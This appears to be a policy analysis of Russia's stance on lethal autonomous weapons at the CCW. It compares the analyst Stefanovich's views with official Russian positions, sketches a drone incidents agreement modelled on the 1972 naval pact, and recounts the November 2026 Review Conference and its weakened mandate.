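Nadibaidze reviewed Russia's written and spoken statements at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022. She attributes its position partly to its leaders' view that Russia is one of several centres of power in the world, with a right to equal treatment by the others. On her reading, Russia warns against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones because it fears that a group of Western states will write rules to suit themselves, and it leaves decisions about human control to each state to defend sovereignty. The consensus rule matters to Russia in much the same way as its Security Council veto.

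Nadibaidze accepts that Russia opposes limits partly because it wants the weapons, but thinks this explanation is incomplete. Russia is behind the United States and China in AI, and a country that expects to stay behind ought to favour limits on the leaders.

That argument is not very strong, because military interest is probably enough to explain why Russia opposes a treaty. A government that is behind its rivals may doubt that it could catch them cheating, since software is hard to inspect, and may want autonomous weapons to make up for a shortage of soldiers. Nadibaidze's material ends just after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and the war has since given Russia far more reason to want these weapons. The United States also opposes a treaty on similar grounds, though it is already recognized as a great power.

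Identity better explains how Russia makes its case. In March 2022, its delegation held up the GGE over procedure, complaining that European sanctions had put it at a disadvantage. The delay brought Russia no obvious military benefit. In its 2025 submission, Russia called the Western-led summits on "responsible" military AI destructive, although they cannot bind anyone. It complained, among other things, that such meetings exclude major developers, "including the Russian Federation".

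Nadibaidze suggests that campaigners talk less about humanitarian principles, which Russian officials distrust, and more about accidents, hacking, escalation and nuclear deterrence, the subjects Stefanovich focuses on.

### Stefanovich and the ministry, claim by claim

| The government's claim | What Stefanovich has said | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Existing IHL is enough | Asked in 2019 for additions to conventions, to deal with encounters between rival states' autonomous systems | Difference on that case; otherwise silence |
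| New bans are premature | It is "unrealistic" to abolish all autonomy in combat systems | Partial agreement |
| Each state decides how to exercise human control | The United States is "rather cynical" in pressing "meaningful human control" on others; states could be more open | Partial agreement, for other reasons |
| The GGE is the right forum | Has not mentioned the GGE | Silence |
| LAWS can reduce errors and harm to civilians | Autonomous combat systems could reduce casualties | Broad agreement |
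| AI in decision support helps to reduce risk | Officers may come to rely on it alone | Difference |
| The official who orders the use is responsible | AI blurs human responsibility | Difference in emphasis |

The partial agreement on bans is more limited than it appears. Stefanovich calls it unrealistic to abolish all autonomy, but few delegates propose that. Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. He could hold his view and still favour a ban on, for instance, autonomous weapons that target people.

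The ministry objects to the concept of "meaningful human control" itself. Stefanovich's objection is to the Americans' conduct, which someone could find cynical even while thinking the standard excellent. His criticism is also hard to apply to the Geneva talks, where the United States was helping Russia remove such language in September 2026.

Stefanovich also differs slightly from the ministry on openness, since the ministry offers only voluntary exchanges, subject to national security and trade secrets. But the difference may matter little in practice, given his doubts about transparency in November 2026.

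His remark that month about "the relevant UN platforms" may not refer to the GGE, but it fits official policy. Russia opposes moving the talks on LAWS out of the CCW, but in 2025 it welcomed talks in the UN Disarmament Commission on aspects of military AI that other bodies do not cover.

The clearest disagreement is about decision support, though neither side seems to have noticed it. In 2024 and 2025, Russia's list of ways to minimise the risks included "prioritizing" AI for gathering and processing the information that commanders need. Russia presumably reasons that AI does less harm when it advises a person than when it fires a weapon. Stefanovich thinks the advisory role may be more dangerous, at least where nuclear weapons are concerned. He does not want to keep AI out of headquarters, but he would be unlikely to list it as a safety measure without saying how officers should check its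 output.

This also affects responsibility. Russia asks that the official in charge have "adequate knowledge and skills" in operating the system. The officer Stefanovich worries about might easily meet that requirement, sign the order and accept the blame, while having only the information the computer gave him.

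## Does Stefanovich think binding rules are possible, and do events bear him out?

In the 2019 article, after listing what the Russian armed forces want from AI, from logistics up to "direct combat operations", Stefanovich wrote that in such conditions it is "difficult to talk about any external restrictions". Yet he also wrote that encounters between the autonomous systems of different states require "good old international law".

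He did not explain how the two fit together, but the first is probably about what a state builds and uses within its own forces, and the second about how its machines behave towards another state's. A government that refuses any limit on its arsenal may still accept rules of conduct, because it benefits when its rival follows them too. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other without limiting either fleet.

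Some of the tension remains, because a rule that a drone must turn away from a foreign drone is also an external restriction, and it governs software that navies would rather keep secret.

Stefanovich added that no "rule-based order" would be enough here. Russian officials use that phrase for rules that Western governments write among themselves and expect everyone to follow. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so his preference for treaties is partly political.

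### The remedies he names

In his 2019 article, he suggests adding to "the relevant international conventions" and concluding bilateral agreements to prevent incidents. Both would be binding. The bilateral agreements look easier, since two governments can conclude one without waiting for others. He also wants states to tell each other what they intend to do with military AI, so that they are less likely to escalate by mistake. Russia might explain, for instance, that a new program in its early-warning system estimates the size of an attack but cannot issue orders. Other governments would have no way to check this, but they could ask about it. He wants these consultations always to cover nuclear modernisation and doctrine, because foreigners may misjudge Russia's forces.

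By 2025 Stefanovich was asking for less: because universal rules for new technology are so hard to agree on, he proposed that countries state unilaterally what they consider acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. His examples include Russia's commitment not to be the first to put weapons in space and the American initiative on the responsible military use of AI. The second is a little surprising, since Russia has called Western-led summits on the same theme destructive. He thinks such declarations are "far from ideal" but perhaps good enough to begin with.

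He also suggested a shared glossary to help unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II dialogue. His model is a lexicon of space security that the UN's disarmament research institute published in 2023. He admits that a glossary could become a problem in itself, and he is probably right, since the GGE has argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is.

In the same article, Stefanovich is bolder about other technologies. He thinks states might limit a narrow category of missile, such as ground-launched hypersonic ones, and widen the limits later. He also thinks the great powers might agree not to attack certain satellites and ground stations. He proposes nothing comparable for AI. One likely reason, though he does not say so, is that inspectors can count launchers but not algorithms.

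None of Stefanovich's known articles or comments endorses or rejects a ban on LAWS, so quoting him for or against a treaty is guesswork. His remark that abolishing all autonomy is "unrealistic" doesn't show whether he would support such a ban. He may well have an opinion that he has not published.

### An illustration: two drones under the sea

The best-known example of what Stefanovich asks for is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he does not mention. It requires ships that shadow the other side's vessels to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at those vessels. Each government gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés and meet every year to review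 how the agreement is working.

Suppose that one navy's uncrewed underwater vehicle is mapping the seabed when it detects a rival navy's vehicle, which is guarding the approach to a submarine base. Neither has a link to the shore. Under an agreement modelled on the 1972 one, engineers would have to program both vehicles to keep a minimum distance, avoid anything that looks like an attack run, and withdraw if they cannot identify the other vehicle. The navies would have announced any exercise in the area beforehand. If one vehicle disappeared, its owner would ask about it through the agreed channel, and the other navy would have to report what it knew.

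That last duty might be the most useful, because a government that gets a prompt answer about a missing drone is less likely to assume that someone is hunting its submarines.

The two navies could not apply the old text unchanged. It defines a ship partly by the commissioned officer in command and the crew under naval discipline, so a vehicle with nobody aboard would not count. Several of its rules depend on signals that crews can see or hear by radio. Underwater drones would need to identify themselves by sound, which would also give away their positions. The navies might accept a signal that the vehicles send only at close range, when they have probably already detected each other.

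Compliance would be easier to judge than with most rules on autonomy, because a navy can record how a foreign drone moves without seeing its code. The navy could not tell whether a dangerous manoeuvre came from an order, a fault or something the software had learned, but it could ask at the annual meeting.

Such an agreement would not address most of what the Geneva talks cover. It would not stop either country from building a loitering munition that picks out people by their shape or body heat, or from sending it into a town. It also would not cover software that proposes targets to an officer, the number of drones each side may own, or any third country's weapons. It is a peacetime agreement, so in a war civilians would still depend on humanitarian law for protection.

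### The Seventh Review Conference

In November 2026, the CCW's members met to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on LAWS, which was a fairly direct test of Stefanovich's scepticism about external restrictions.

Support for binding rules was large and growing. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that the number of states accepting the GGE's draft elements as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 to more than 70 within a year. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

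Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gives a figure of around 100. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members.

Governments had several timetables to choose from. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter, reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a finished draft within a year. A draft mandate from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, allowed an extra year, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*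 (2026). The United States offered a much slower plan.

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

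Israel shared the American and Russian view that existing law was enough, according to Reuters' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In a working paper of 4 November, the United States added that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification, 日本時事新聞 reported. That is an advantage because armies now change how they use drones within months. But the American timetable would have delayed even a first version until after the deadlines for a draft in both treaty proposals.

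Russia held up the conference before delegates reached the mandate. On the first day it blocked the agenda, in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described as a dispute over the rights of observers. Reuters reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure then forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. States never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they did not carry out the formal review of the convention and its protocols, which is the purpose of a Review Conference. The final document records these failures without naming the countries responsible.

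By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, the main parts of the proposed mandate for a protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. Through Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up one point after another. They replaced the protocol with an instrument that would contain binding and non-binding provisions and presumably become a protocol, and then dropped the presumption that it would become one.

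At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow's instructions did not allow negotiations of any kind, though some delegates suspected that this was a tactic.

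Løvold's account reflects support for a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed its central point. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". The United States also opposed a binding mandate, but it probably had little need to veto one while Russia was doing so.

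### What the new mandate allows

Under the decision, the GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its previous mandate, which CCW (2025) reproduces, was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group can therefore move from listing what a document might contain to drafting it.

The instrument is supposed to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to LAWS and how states should implement them, according to 日本時事新聞. The group must also consider whether to codify and develop the law. Its 2028 report will recommend a legal form for the text, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. It still works by consensus, so Russia can block a protocol in 2028, as it blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026.

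The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" (press release quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair, since the GGE could have lost its mandate altogether.

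The outcome mostly supports Stefanovich's doubts about external restrictions, at least for the countries he writes about. Russia would not even agree to negotiate a text that might turn out to be voluntary. But "difficult to talk about" is too broad, because about a hundred governments were willing to do much more than talk. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons by the same procedure, before any army had used them, and 111 states have since joined that protocol. Stefanovich's explanation, that restrictions are hard when armed forces want the technology, fits both cases, since armies had little need of blinding lasers but expect a great deal from autonomy.

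The conference is a poor test of his call for international law to govern encounters between rival machines, such as rules two navies might agree on for their drones. Delegates were arguing about how each state should apply humanitarian law to its own weapons. Russia might be more willing to sign an agreement with the United States alone, because it would have the equal standing it values and nobody could accuse it of giving in to a Western majority.

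### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to go elsewhere. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be prepared to consider a process outside the current framework.

The CCW's record strengthens the case for negotiating a treaty elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the *Guardian* pointed out that the convention has produced no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol is a partial exception, but it deals mainly with clearing explosives after a war. Outside the CCW, supporters could write the prohibitions that the GGE failed to agree on. Above all, the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

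Supporters can also point to the 1997 mine-ban treaty. The United States never joined, but for decades its forces hardly used anti-personnel mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons might put similar pressure on countries that stay out. It would also bind its members, some of which make weapons or parts for them, and companies there might have to give up certain products.

The main argument against such a treaty is that it would leave out the countries most likely to use the weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, whose neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea. If Japan accepted limits and they did not, it would restrain only itself. The Japanese government said in 2024 that for rules to be effective, all the countries concerned must take part, including those with advanced technology.

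Withdrawals from the mine-ban treaty also support this side. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. If governments will abandon a long-standing ban on an old and fairly crude weapon, they may be even less willing to give up a weapon they expect to decide future battles. Russia and the United States could also use a rival process as a reason to let the GGE wither.

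The objection about absent powers loses some force because it also applies to a CCW protocol. Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out, as it did with the mine ban. It presumably resisted because a protocol adopted with its consent would be harder to dismiss, and because a text that claims to clarify existing law might seem to apply to everyone. A treaty made elsewhere would put less pressure on Russia, but it would still protect some civilians from its members' weapons, and the CCW has nothing better to offer before 2028.

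An outside treaty would do very little about the danger that Stefanovich describes, because rules for encounters between the drones of nuclear powers are useless unless those powers accept them, however many other states sign. But two nuclear powers could conclude an incidents agreement at any time without the consent of anyone in Geneva.
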